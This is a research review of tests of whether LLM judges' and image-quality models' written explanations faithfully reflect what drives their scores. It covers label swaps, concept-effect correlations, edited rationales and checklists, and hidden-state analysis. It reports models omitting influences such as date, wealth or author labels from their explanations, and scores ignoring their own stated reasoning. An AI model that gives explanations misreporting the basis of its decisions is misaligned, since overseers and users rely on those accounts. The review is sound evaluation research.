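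The many ties are reasonable, since people also called most of these pairs ties. But a judge that always answered "tie" would be perfectly stable, so the results provide little evidence of how well the protocol would resist the influence of labels when one summary is clearly better. The judge also sees the labels while it takes notes, so a label could influence which passages it quotes, and keeping the notes fixed would preserve that influence.

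### Whether ignoring cues is enough

Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance, the stability of verdicts and explanations when labels change, as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. It isn't sufficient partly because resistance to one label is weak evidence of resistance to another. On ELI5, GPT-4o's shift was 2 points for gender labels and 30 points for date labels.

Adding more labels to the test would still miss many influences, such as length, that are part of the answer itself. Tapwal and colleagues tested length by padding one summary with redundant text. This shifted verdicts towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points when judges gave a verdict directly, and by at most 2 points with Proof-Before-Preference. But the researchers chose this change in advance, and a judge that passed all of these tests could still misreport the influence of any feature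 that nobody thought to vary.

### Comparing effects with mentions

*Walk the Talk?* covers more of the input by testing every concept that a helper model finds in a question. The helper, GPT-4o, lists the concepts, such as the ages of two job candidates, and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answers to the changed question and the answers to the original, averaged over the changes:

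effect = average of Σ p′(y) · log(p′(y) / p(y)).

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and p′(y) is its probability after the change. The effect is zero if the probabilities stay the same. If a model splits its answers 90% to 10% before the change and evenly afterwards, the effect is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

The helper also reads the explanations and records how often they imply that each concept mattered. Faithfulness is the Pearson correlation between the concepts' effects and these rates. It is high if the explanations cite influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

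In one question, a rich man and a low-income man sign up to help with a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model must say which man is "generally incompetent" or answer that this is undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
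| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

These figures give a correlation of 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and −0.50 for GPT-4o. Three concepts are too few for a stable estimate, so the researchers used a statistical model that pools information across questions and got 0.72 and −0.34. The 90% intervals were still wide, from 0.17 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from −0.92 to 0.28 for GPT-4o.

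GPT-4o almost always answered that the question was undetermined, and explained that both men's behaviour was ambiguous. When the information about wealth was removed, it often chose the man who asked for help, though his behaviour was just as ambiguous. According to *Walk the Talk?*, the mention of wealth had made the model cautious, probably because of safety training. The explanation was still unfaithful because it left out the influence of wealth, but developers may have wanted that influence.

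Over 30 questions about social bias, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, with widely overlapping intervals. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. One medical question was about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than anything else in the description, with an effect of 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

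The same method would work for an evaluator, with the change in the average score replacing the divergence. But the helper sometimes makes mistakes in its edits, and correlated concepts are hard to separate. The correlation is also hard to estimate when the effects vary little. On the bake-sale question, for example, all three effects were 0.03 for Claude, and its faithfulness score of 0.45 had an interval from −0.18 to 1.00.

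### When an omission counts against an explanation

Planted labels are artificial, and real evaluation prompts rarely state that an answer dates from 1950. A judge might also be right to consider the date, since an old answer to a factual question is more likely to be outdated. That would justify some of the shifts in score, but the explanations should still have mentioned the date.

The rate at which judges disclose the influence of one sentence in one position may not hold for other sentences or positions. Disclosure varies with the type of influence. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but did not disclose their bias when they knew an answer had been refined. The size of an influence varies too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which tested judges that inspect records of an AI agent's work, found that a cue stating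 that a failure had occurred moved verdicts far more than a request to check for one. Cues attributed to a domain expert had the largest effect, and cues in the middle of the record had about half the effect of those in the opening instructions or the final message.

Mentions are also hard to count accurately. A program that searches for "blue" will miss a paraphrase such as "the colour of the suit". Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no such paraphrases, but the explanations they checked were only about a sentence long. The problem is more serious in longer reasoning, where Zaman and Srivastava's automatic check missed most of the mentions. Marioriyad and colleagues count "the newer response reflects more current information" as a mention of the date. It is less clear whether "the information seems outdated" should count, since a judge could write this about an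 answer without a date label.

A short explanation can reasonably leave out a minor influence, but if swapping two labels reverses the verdict, the labels were not a minor influence on that pair. On the concept-level measure, a short explanation can still score high if it cites only the most influential concept, but not if it cites only a trivial one.

The instructions may also discourage disclosure. Under the ELI5 prompt, the judge had to decide "considering correctness and clarity", so by citing the author's education it would have admitted to breaking the instructions. It may therefore leave out the influence more because it has learned which justifications are acceptable than because it cannot report it. The reader is misled either way, but if this is the cause, asking the judge directly whether the labels affected its verdict might help. It could also produce more false admissions, such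 as citing an ethnicity label that had no effect.

### Asking models to correct their explanations

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) tested whether a model can improve its own explanation. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It then receives feedback on the explanation and rewrites it, up to three times, while the answer stays the same. In one version, the model writes the feedback as a free-form critique. In the others, the feedback is a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer. Either the model picks these words, or the researchers identify them from its attention weights or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each word.

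The study tested four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets on common sense and logic. GPT-4o inserted an adjective or adverb into each question in 20 ways. The table covers only the insertions that changed the answer, and gives the share of explanations that did not mention the inserted word.

| Explanation | Inserted word missing |
|---|---|
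| First version | 54.8% |
| Most typical of 20 samples | 49.7% |
| Revised after a free-form critique | 47.6% |
| Revised with words the model picked | 37.2% |
| Revised with words from gradients | 36.3% |
| Revised with words from attention weights | 36.0% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Wang and Atanasova conclude that models can refine their explanations to better reflect their actual reasoning, and can identify the important words almost as well as the calculations can.

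However, the test favours this method. An explanation passes if it contains the inserted word, and the feedback lists five words from the input for the model to include in its explanation. The inputs are short, often two sentences, so the inserted word has a good chance of being among the five even if the model can't identify its own reasons. Revised explanations were also longer, which makes any given word more likely to appear. Length doesn't fully explain the improvement, because free-form critiques produced the longest explanations but improved the least from revision. Giving the model five random words from the input would show how much of the remaining improvement comes from using the words that mattered.

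Wang and Atanasova did not test judges, and the task would be harder for them. The LitBench stories are usually 100 to 300 words long, so a judge would have to pick out "2025" or "human" from several hundred other words.

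## Whether the score changes when the explanation is changed

To test whether a score depends on the explanation, researchers keep the item the same, edit the explanation, and have the evaluator score the item again. Swapping labels, by contrast, changes the evaluator's input and lets it write a new explanation. Editing the explanation only makes sense for evaluators that write it before the score. Researchers also have to place the edited text in the evaluator's output so that the evaluator continues from it as if it had written it.

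Tests of this kind go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues edited a language model's reasoning or cut it short before asking for the answer. The table shows four possible edits to an evaluator's explanation. In each case, the evaluator has given a news summary 2 out of 5 for accuracy after writing "The summary gives the wrong year for the merger. It also misnames the chief executive."

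| Edit | If the score stays at 2 | If the score changes |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate: keep only the first sentence | The second sentence made no difference | The second sentence mattered, or the evaluator treats shorter explanations differently |
| Corrupt: write that the year is right | The evaluator did not use the statement, or checked the summary and overrode it | The statement affects the score, provided that the score rises |
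| Swap: insert the explanation of a flawless summary | The score comes mainly from the summary | The score follows the text, provided that it moves towards 5 |
| Filler: replace the words with dots | The wording made no difference, though the extra computation may have | The wording mattered, or the dots disrupted the evaluator |

An evaluator that relies on its explanation may still give the same score after part of the explanation is deleted. If the explanation lists two mistakes and either is enough for a score of 2, deleting the sentence about one of them won't change the score, even if the evaluator scores strictly from the text. Replacing the whole explanation with one that supports a different score avoids this problem. Researchers have also tried this swap on image-quality models.

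An unchanged score also doesn't prove that the explanation was unfaithful, since the evaluator may have lowered the score because of the wrong year and separately written that reason down.

### Editing a list of marked errors

*How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) tested evaluators that mark errors in machine-written text, the product of natural language generation (NLG). For each error, the evaluator gives the words at fault, a comment and a severity from 1 to 5. It then scores the whole text from 1 to 5. The researchers prompted three models, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B, to evaluate summaries from two datasets and stories from a third.

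They then changed the severities, had a language model rewrite the comments to sound milder or harsher, deleted errors, or added invented ones. The most drastic edit marked the entire text as a maximum-severity error that "completely compromises the quality of this text". The table shows the percentage of scores that changed across the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Edit | Lowest | Median | Highest |
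|---|---|---|---|
| Lower severities by 2 | 21 | 29 | 48 |
| Raise severities by 2 | 21 | 49 | 68 |
| Make comments milder by 2 levels | 19 | 39 | 59 |
| Make comments harsher by 2 levels | 8 | 23 | 60 |
| Lower severities and make comments milder | 43 | 56 | 93 |
| Raise severities and make comments harsher | 26 | 59 | 79 |
| Delete two errors | 7 | 37 | 80 |
| Add two errors | 8 | 27 | 50 |
| Mark the whole text as a critical error | 19 | 47 | 71 |

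These figures only approximate the failure rates because they count any change, even one in the wrong direction, and include texts whose score was already at the end of the scale and could not move as expected.

Nemotron's detailed results from rating the factual consistency of summaries show that limited room for scores to move was not the only cause. When the researchers lowered the severity of every error by two, 74% of the summaries with a score of 4 still did not reach 5. When they raised the severities, over 90% of the summaries with a score of 5 kept it. About 10% of the top-rated summaries lost points when the severities fell by one, then regained them when the severities fell by two. Across the experiments, deleting errors from the explanations lowered the score in about 1–3% of cases, and in up to 18% for some models and criteria.

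Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the evaluators respond more to the wording of the comments than to the severity numbers. The counts support this only for milder edits, where rewriting the comments changed more scores in seven of the nine combinations. For harsher edits, changing the numbers had the larger effect in seven of the nine.

An evaluator may reasonably keep its score after some of these edits, because it still has the text in its input. If someone adds a critical error to the error list for a good story, the high score is still accurate. The test can't distinguish an evaluator that ignores its error list from one that checks the list against the text. In either case, a user who disagrees with an error's severity rating can't assume that correcting it will change the score. Some metrics avoid this problem by calculating the score from the listed errors.

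### Editing a checklist that determines the grade

A list of errors suggests which way a score should move but not by how much. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks in which the text before the answer determines the answer exactly. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each point on a checklist True or False, and the grade is the number of points marked True.

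Let c be the model's checklist, s its grade, and g(c) the grade that the checklist implies. The researchers edit the checklist to c*, put it in place of the original, and let the model give a new grade s*. Their two measures are

self-consistency = share of cases with s = g(c)

strong faithfulness = share of cases with s = g(c) and s* = g(c*).

One student had to explain why removing each successive electron from a silicon atom takes more energy. Qwen3 8B marked seven of the eight points True and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed the entry for whether the student had correctly related potential energy to ionization energy from True to False. The model then gave a 6, so the case counts towards both measures. If it had given a 7 again, the case would have counted only towards self-consistency.

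The table gives averages over 12 models, in per cent. The models' built-in reasoning modes were off.

| Task | Text before the answer | Self-consistency | Strong faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade a chemistry answer | Checklist | 63 | 46 |
| Check a factual claim | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | 70 | 46 |
| Check a statement against a table | A query to run on the table | 29 | 22 |
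| Predict a program's output | The value of each variable, step by step | 46 | 23 |

The first column shows that models often contradicted their own text before anyone edited it. For another student's answer, Qwen3 8B marked four points True but gave a 6. *Breaking the Chain* treats 6 as the grade this checklist supports, although the counting rule gives 4, so the measurements may contain some errors. When the researchers inserted the correct checklist, with two points marked True, the model gave a 2.

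A model might give the wrong grade after an edit because it disregarded the checklist or because it miscounted. To separate these causes, Somov and colleagues had eight models pass their checklists, queries or traces to a program that worked out the answer. The gap between the two measures then fell below three percentage points in most cases, which they take as evidence that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation. But in this version the model only has to copy the text, so the result shows that most models can copy an edited checklist correctly without showing whether they base their own grades on it.

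Miscounting is a less likely explanation for the programming task. In one example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 8. The researchers changed the intermediate value in the model's text from 4 to 7, which implies an output of 14. A model that works directly from the code will still answer 8, which is correct for the program but ignores the edited text. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, had a self-consistency of 74% on this task but a strong faithfulness of 16%. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models solve the problem from the code without using the text.

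Models also followed edits more often when the edits introduced a mistake than when they corrected one. A teacher who corrects a wrong entry may therefore find that the grade does not change to match. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the corrections were all for cases in which the model's own checklist was wrong, and these were probably harder.

Telling models to trust the edited text had mixed effects. With the strongest instruction, Qwen3 8B's strong faithfulness rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 21% on factual claims. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edit raised strong faithfulness on chemistry to 73%. On factual claims, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% and self-consistency, the model's agreement with its own text, from 72% to 93%. Strong faithfulness there fell from 31% to 29%, so the model's answers did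 not depend more on that text.

### Whether an explanation supports the model's own verdict

An explanation written after the verdict can still be tested for whether it would support that verdict. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 explains both why a hotel review is genuine and why the same review is fake. Both explanations cite the review's positive language, so that reason can't explain why the model would choose one answer over the other.

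Their measure compares the odds of the verdict with and without the explanation. For a review x, an explanation c and a verdict s, with ¬s for the opposite verdict,

consistency = log[p(s | x, c) / p(¬s | x, c)] − log[p(s | x) / p(¬s | x)].

Suppose a model gives "genuine" a probability of 80%. If adding the explanation to the input raises this to 95%, the consistency is log(19) − log(4) = 1.56. If the explanation instead lowers the probability to 60%, the consistency is log(1.5) − log(4) = −0.98. The model would still answer "genuine", but its explanation counts as evidence against that answer. An explanation that leaves the probabilities unchanged scores zero. Tapwal and colleagues treat zero as the ideal for a judge, whereas Zhao and Daumé want the explanation to make the verdict more probable.

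Zhao and Daumé tested three models that they had trained to detect fake hotel and product reviews. The score was negative for 61.7% of Yi-1.5's explanations, 75.4% of Llama-2's and 85.6% of Mistral's. They call explanations with negative scores inconsistent and therefore unfaithful.

That inference may be too strong. The models had learned to answer immediately after the review, so text in between was unfamiliar and might have lowered their confidence regardless of its content. Measuring the effect of irrelevant text would show how much of the result this unfamiliarity explains. The scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. Rank correlations between the scores from different wordings ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.6, which makes the score of any one explanation uncertain. The task was classifying reviews, so the percentages may not apply to models that score quality.

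To improve consistency, the researchers sampled 80 explanations for each review and trained the models to prefer the highest-scoring explanations to the lowest-scoring ones. On hotel reviews, the average score rose from −5.6 to −0.5 for Mistral, from −3.9 to 2.7 for Llama-2 and from 1.3 to 5.1 for Yi-1.5. Scores on product reviews also rose, but the average stayed below zero in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, which means that the typical explanation in those cases still weakened the verdict it was supposed to justify.

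Zhao and Daumé then checked whether the new explanations revealed more about the models' behaviour. They trained "student" models on 10 or 20 of the original model's verdicts, with their explanations, and had them predict its verdicts on new reviews without explanations. Students trained on the more consistent explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points higher (out of 100) than students trained on the earlier ones.

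The gain shows that the explanations became more informative, but not necessarily about how the original model decides. That model classified reviews well, with F1 scores above 90, so anything that helps a student recognise fake reviews also helps it predict the model's verdicts. An explanation that mentions vague praise could help even if the model had relied on something else.

### Predicting a score from the explanation alone

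The same problem affects tests of sufficiency, in which a second model tries to predict the score from the explanation alone. Chu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale Behind Essay Scores*, ran such a test on about 13,000 essays by American high school students. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B wrote assessments of each essay's traits, such as content and organization. Five smaller models then learned to predict the human scores for each trait, either from the essay or from the assessments alone.

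The researchers measured agreement with the human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and about 0 means agreement no better than chance. On nearly all traits, most of the models that saw only the assessments reached over 80% of the agreement they had with the essays. Pegasus reached only about 40% with GPT-3.5's assessments and 50% with Llama's. How sufficient an explanation is therefore depends partly on which model uses it to predict the score.

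Chu and colleagues, following earlier work, call this a test of faithfulness. But GPT-3.5 and Llama wrote their assessments without giving scores, so they had no scores to explain. The scores to be predicted came from people who had graded the essays independently. The assessments predicted those scores well because they described the essays well, but they clearly weren't a record of how the human raters had decided.

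An evaluator's explanation could predict its score even if the evaluator didn't use the explanation to produce the score. If the explanation accurately lists an essay's strengths and weaknesses, a second reader can use the list to estimate any sensible score for that essay.

A failed sufficiency test can be more informative. If capable readers who know the scoring scale can't predict an evaluator's scores from its explanations, the explanations probably leave out something that affects the scores. The readers must be capable because a weak reader can fail even when the explanations are adequate, as Pegasus did with the same assessments that the other models used successfully.

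When the small models read GPT-3.5's assessments along with the essay, their agreement with human raters usually improved. Averaged over all traits, agreement rose from 0.695 to 0.708 for T5, the best of the small models, and from 0.626 to 0.695 for Flan-T5. The assessments did affect the scores here, but they were written by GPT-3.5, not by the models that gave the scores.

### When the verdict forms inside the model

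Editing an explanation can show whether its wording affects the verdict, but not what else the verdict might depend on. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for these other influences by editing the hidden states of 41 judges. Each judge receives a question and two answers and gives probabilities for the possible verdicts. The description of the setup doesn't mention a rationale before the verdict, so as far as the paper shows, the results apply to verdicts given without one.

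A language model computes its output in a series of layers, each of which updates the hidden state. The researchers ran each judge on a pair of answers, then again with the answers swapped. They copied the hidden state at the verdict position from one run into the other at one of ten depths and let the remaining layers run. The decision depth is the shallowest depth at which copying changed the verdict for most of the 8 to 12 pairs tested. To find when the verdict becomes readable, they applied the model's output layer to the hidden state at every depth and noted the first depth that gave the final verdict.

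For the median judge, copying the hidden state could change the verdict starting 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict became readable only at 91%. The order was the same for 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that the middle layers already hold the deciding information, in a form that later layers can use but the output layer can't yet read. The 58% figure is approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths and a few pairs. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision came later, at 90% to 100% of the depth.

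These depths describe the computation at one position in the text. They don't show whether a judge that writes its rationale first has determined its verdict before writing. By the time such a judge reaches the verdict position, the rationale is part of its input, and the middle layers could have derived the verdict from it.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) argues that this happens in a judge that writes its reasoning before its verdict. The judge makes its decision while writing the reasoning, and the verdict only copies it. Measuring decision depth at the verdict would then locate the copying rather than the earlier decision.

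Models often failed to follow the edited checklists, and this result may be different because free prose often ends with a conclusion such as "B is therefore better", while a checklist does not state the grade. A judge could copy that conclusion without relying on the reasons before it. The verdict would then reverse if the conclusion were changed, but not if only the reasons were.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that a judge's hidden states can contain better information than its verdict reflects. On a set of comparisons in which the worse answer looks better on the surface, 50 judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time on average. A small classifier, trained on the same judges' hidden states and some human labels, agreed with the human labels 84.6% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, it still agreed 68.6% of the time.

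If a judge can use this information when it writes but not when it decides, it could give a good reason with a bad verdict, as Con-J did in the question about reversing a list of words. This is a conjecture, since Mukherjee and Sitaram did not study rationales and do not claim that the judges used the information their classifier found. To test whether something other than the words of the rationale affects the verdict, one could edit the hidden state just before the judge starts writing, keep those words fixed, and see whether the verdict changes.

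## Image quality: whether the score depends on the written reasoning

Image quality scores are hard to explain in writing because the evidence is visual and fine-grained. The model has to detect details such as faint noise or the small blocks that JPEG compression leaves. Its rationale can mention these details but can't reproduce them, whereas a rationale for a chemistry grade can quote the student's answer. According to *Reasoning as Representation*, a 512 × 384 pixel image takes up about 1,000 tokens of a model's input, while a rationale about its quality takes fewer than 100.

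The same paper includes two models' descriptions of a photograph of the White House behind a bed of tulips. Both models described the image as clear and the red of the flowers as vibrant, and both reported no serious distortion. One model gave the image 4.70 and the other 3.92, so a reader could not have worked out either score from the descriptions.

Training does little to make a model's score depend on its written reasoning, because mean opinion scores (MOS) come without reasons. Li, Zhang and colleagues, who built Q-Insight, suspect that general pre-training teaches models to recognise objects and scenes and to ignore subtle distortions. *Building Reasonable Inference for Vision-Language Models in Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2025) describes models that write that an image is clear and then rate it as poor.

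### From rating words to written reasoning

Q-Align, an influential earlier model, scores pictures without reasoning in text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues based *Q-Align* (2024) on the observation that human raters learn and use words such as "poor" and "good" rather than numbers. For training, the team divides the range of MOS values into five equal parts labelled bad, poor, fair, good and excellent, as its entry in *AIS 2024 Challenge on Video Quality Assessment of User-Generated Content* (2024) explains. On a scale from 1 to 5, each part is 0.8 wide, so a photograph with a MOS of 2.3 gets the label "poor".

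To recover a number, Q-Align uses the probabilities of the five words. *Low-Biased General Annotated Dataset Generation* (2024), which uses Q-Align as a scorer, gives the calculation. With z₁ to z₅ for the model's raw outputs for the words from "bad" to "excellent",

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), and score = Σ i · pᵢ.

If the probabilities for the street photograph are 0.20 for bad, 0.55 for poor, 0.20 for fair and 0.05 for good, the score is 0.20 + 1.10 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 2.1.

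Q-Insight and VisualQuality-R1 both write a rationale before the score, and both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text. Q-Insight's training rewards scores within 0.35 of the mean opinion score (MOS). It also trains the model to identify distortions. An output earns part of that reward for naming the right type of distortion, and the rest only if the severity is also right.

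VisualQuality-R1's training rewards correct ranking. If s is one of the model's several scores for a picture, the probability that this picture is better than another is

p = Φ( (s − m′) / √(v + v′ + γ) ),

where m′ is the other picture's mean score, v and v′ are the variances of the two pictures' scores, γ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is √p if viewers preferred this picture and √(1 − p) if they preferred the other. Suppose s is 2.1, m′ is 2.9 and the square root is 0.4. Then p = Φ(−2) ≈ 0.02, and the reward is 0.99 if viewers preferred the other picture and 0.15 if they preferred this one.

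Neither rule uses the rationale, but the rationales change during training. Wu, Zou and colleagues give the example of a picture that software had enlarged and sharpened. Before training, the model wrote that the details were clear and gave the picture 4.80. After training, it wrote that the details weren't very sharp and that someone might have applied a filter, and gave it 3.00. They describe this as progress from superficial remarks to sophisticated reasoning. The new rationale is more plausible, but it changed together with the score, so the example can't show whether one change led to the other.

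### Attention weights and contributions

*Reasoning as Representation* tests whether Q-Insight's score depends on its written rationale by examining attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier positions in its input and output as it produces each new token. When Q-Insight writes the score, 95% of the attention goes to the rationale and 5% to the picture, not counting the fixed prompt. The paper concludes that training moved the basis of the score from the picture to the text.

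Li and Nishida (2026), in *Understanding Pure Textual Reasoning for Blind Image Quality Assessment*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about models of the same kind. They report attention weights of around 0.06 for tokens outside the image, and they consider even these misleading because the attention values of image tokens are so much larger before scaling that the image determines the score almost entirely. They don't explain this calculation in detail, and the two papers may have counted the weights differently, so the percentages are hard to compare.

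There are general reasons not to treat an attention weight as a contribution, however. In each layer, attention computes a weighted sum

output = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight on position i and vᵢ is what that position supplies. The contribution is the product of the two. Suppose, with single numbers in place of vectors, that the text has a weight of 0.95 and supplies 0.1, while the picture has a weight of 0.05 and supplies 8. The text then contributes 0.095 and the picture 0.4, or about 80% of the total.

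When the model writes "noise", its hidden state at that position also draws on the picture and may store visual details that the written rationale leaves out. The model could then retrieve those details when it later attends to that position. The score could therefore depend mainly on the picture even if 95% of the attention weight is on the text.

### Scoring from the text alone

Li and Nishida also measured how much the text conveys. The model first looks at a picture and writes a rationale. In a new run, it receives only that text and gives a score. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Q-Insight's training on scores as a baseline, then tried three further kinds of training:

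- In chain-of-thought training, the model scores each picture only from the rationale it wrote, and the rationale earns the average reward of the scores it leads to.
- In self-consistency training, the model gives one score with the picture in view and another from the text alone, and both can earn a reward.
- In autoencoder-like training, the model sees the true MOS while it writes the rationale, then has to recover the score from the text.

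The reward was ½(1 + cos(πx/t)) for an error x smaller than a tolerance t, and 0 for larger errors. It fell smoothly from 1 when the error was zero to ½ at half the tolerance. The table gives average PLCC and SRCC over six datasets. For the last column, the researchers deleted rating words such as "good", "moderate" and "poor" from the text.

| Training | Picture available | Text only | Text only, rating words deleted |
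|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.801 / 0.790 | 0.737 / 0.714 | 0.736 / 0.712 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.801 / 0.790 | 0.735 / 0.712 | 0.735 / 0.711 |
| Self-consistency | 0.803 / 0.789 | 0.783 / 0.762 | 0.780 / 0.760 |
| Autoencoder-like | 0.804 / 0.791 | 0.742 / 0.725 | 0.743 / 0.724 |

The baseline's text preserves most but not all of what the model needs to rank pictures, and self-consistency training closes more than half of the gap. Deleting the rating words makes little difference, so the text doesn't achieve this only by stating a verdict, although other words that imply one, such as "sharp", could remain. *Guiding Perception-Reasoning Closer to Human in Blind Image Quality Assessment* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mismatch. Q-Insight and an older model, Q-Instruct, gave inconsistent scores for a picture and for its caption alone, and joint training on reasoning and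 ratings made the scores agree better.

Self-consistency training made the text much more informative, but the scores hardly changed when the picture was available. If those scores had depended mainly on the text, better text should have improved them. This suggests that the model was already getting the information it needed from the picture. However, the test measures sufficiency, so it can't show which source the model uses when both are available.

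### Giving a picture another picture's rationale

Li, Zhu and colleagues (*Of Chains and Gains*, 2026) tested whether the score depends on the written reasoning by keeping the picture the same and changing the text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models on KADID-10k, a dataset of artificially distorted pictures, or on the photographs in KonIQ-10k. Some models learned from Q-Insight's score reward ("score-trained") and others from VisualQuality-R1's ranking reward ("rank-trained"). The base models had no training on image quality.

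In the swap test, the model sees one picture but continues from the rationale that it wrote for another, chosen at random. If the score comes from the picture, it should still correlate with the MOS of the picture shown. If it comes from the text, it should correlate with the MOS of the picture described. In the filler test, meaningless tokens of the same length replace the rationale. These are the SRCC values on KADID-10k, for models trained on that dataset:

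| Model | Own rationale | Swapped, against the picture shown | Swapped, against the picture described | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7B | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.598 | +0.050 |
| Base 32B | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.584 | +0.017 |
| Score-trained 32B | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.667 | −0.013 |
| Score-trained 7B | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 | 0.000 |
| Rank-trained 7B | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.108 | −0.001 |

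The base models' scores follow the wrong rationale almost completely. After training, the 7B models' scores follow the picture. The score-trained 32B model is in between, but its scores still follow the text more closely than the picture. The 7B models show the same pattern on KonIQ-10k, where the base model's SRCC falls from 0.761 to 0.078 and a rank-trained model's falls only from 0.921 to 0.917.

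The formula s = a · q(x) + b · r(c), which splits a score between the picture and the text, turns these correlations into approximate weights. If the model's readings of the picture and the text are equally accurate and equally varied, the ratio of the two swap correlations is about a/b. The text then has about 92% of the weight in the base 7B model, 63% in the score-trained 32B model, 30% in the score-trained 7B model and 10% in the rank-trained one. The assumption is crude, but the text has some weight even in the rank-trained model, where 74% of the scores moved towards the quality of the picture described, compared with roughly half expected by chance.

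The swap may understate how much the trained models use their own text. A rationale from another picture often describes different objects, and a trained model might give it less weight because it doesn't match the image. A harder test would use a rationale that describes the right scene but misreports the image's quality.

### How a model can follow a wrong rationale without needing one

Filler hardly affects any of the models, including the base models that follow a swapped rationale. These results are compatible because a swapped rationale can override a model's own judgment of the image, whereas a model given filler can still rely on that judgment.

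The base model behaves similarly. When it is given a swapped rationale, the definite claims about quality in that text determine the score. Filler contains no such claims, so the model scores from the picture. When the model uses its own rationale, the text and the picture carry much the same information, so removing one has little effect. The base 7B model's scores improve slightly with filler, which suggests that its own rationales sometimes make them worse.

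A swap therefore tests whether the text can override the picture, while filler tests whether the score depends on the text. Li, Zhu and colleagues also shuffled the words of each rationale, which changed SRCC by at most 0.019 in either direction. Shuffling is a weaker test of dependence than filler because words such as "blurry" remain readable in any order.

### Better rationales and better scorers

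Training could raise accuracy by improving the rationales, the model's reading of the picture, or both. To separate these effects, the researchers swapped rationales between each trained model and its base model, always for the same picture. The table gives SRCC on KADID-10k for the four combinations of model and rationale.

| Trained model | Base scorer, base text | Base scorer, trained text | Trained scorer, base text | Trained scorer, trained text |
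|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-trained 7B | 0.601 | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.893 |
| Rank-trained 7B | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.931 |
| Score-trained 32B | 0.576 | 0.792 | 0.659 | 0.819 |

At 7B, using either the rank-trained model or its rationales alone brings most of the gain. Given the rank-trained model's rationales, the base model rises from 0.601 to 0.861, so training made the rationales more informative. But the rank-trained model reaches 0.909 even with the base model's poorer rationales, so it barely uses its own. At 32B, the rationales bring most of the gain, and the trained model does much worse without its own.

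The researchers also tried to change the score by editing hidden states. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, to predict MOS at the last token of the rationale. They then shifted the hidden state at every layer to raise or lower the probe's prediction by up to one point. SRCC changed by at most 0.005, no more than it did after a shift of equal size in an unrelated direction.

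They take this as further evidence that the score doesn't depend on the quality information in the text, but the test is weak. SRCC measures only order, so it would have stayed the same if the shift had raised every score by half a point. The average change in the scores would be more informative. The base models also barely responded to the shift, although the swap test shows that their scores depend heavily on the text, so the shift test can't rule out a weaker dependence. The shift also left the earlier tokens of the rationale unchanged, and the model could still draw on those.

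### Whether reasoning explains generalisation

The main argument for reasoning in image-quality models is that it helps them score unfamiliar pictures. Q-Align, trained on KonIQ-10k, beats Q-Insight on that dataset's test pictures, with an SRCC of 0.940 against 0.916. On CSIQ, a dataset of artificial distortions that neither model was trained on, Q-Insight leads by 0.824 to 0.737. *Reasoning as Representation* attributes this lead to compressing pictures into text, which discards details peculiar to one dataset. In support, it reports that language components trained on two different datasets gave nearly equal results on new datasets when paired with the same original image encoder.

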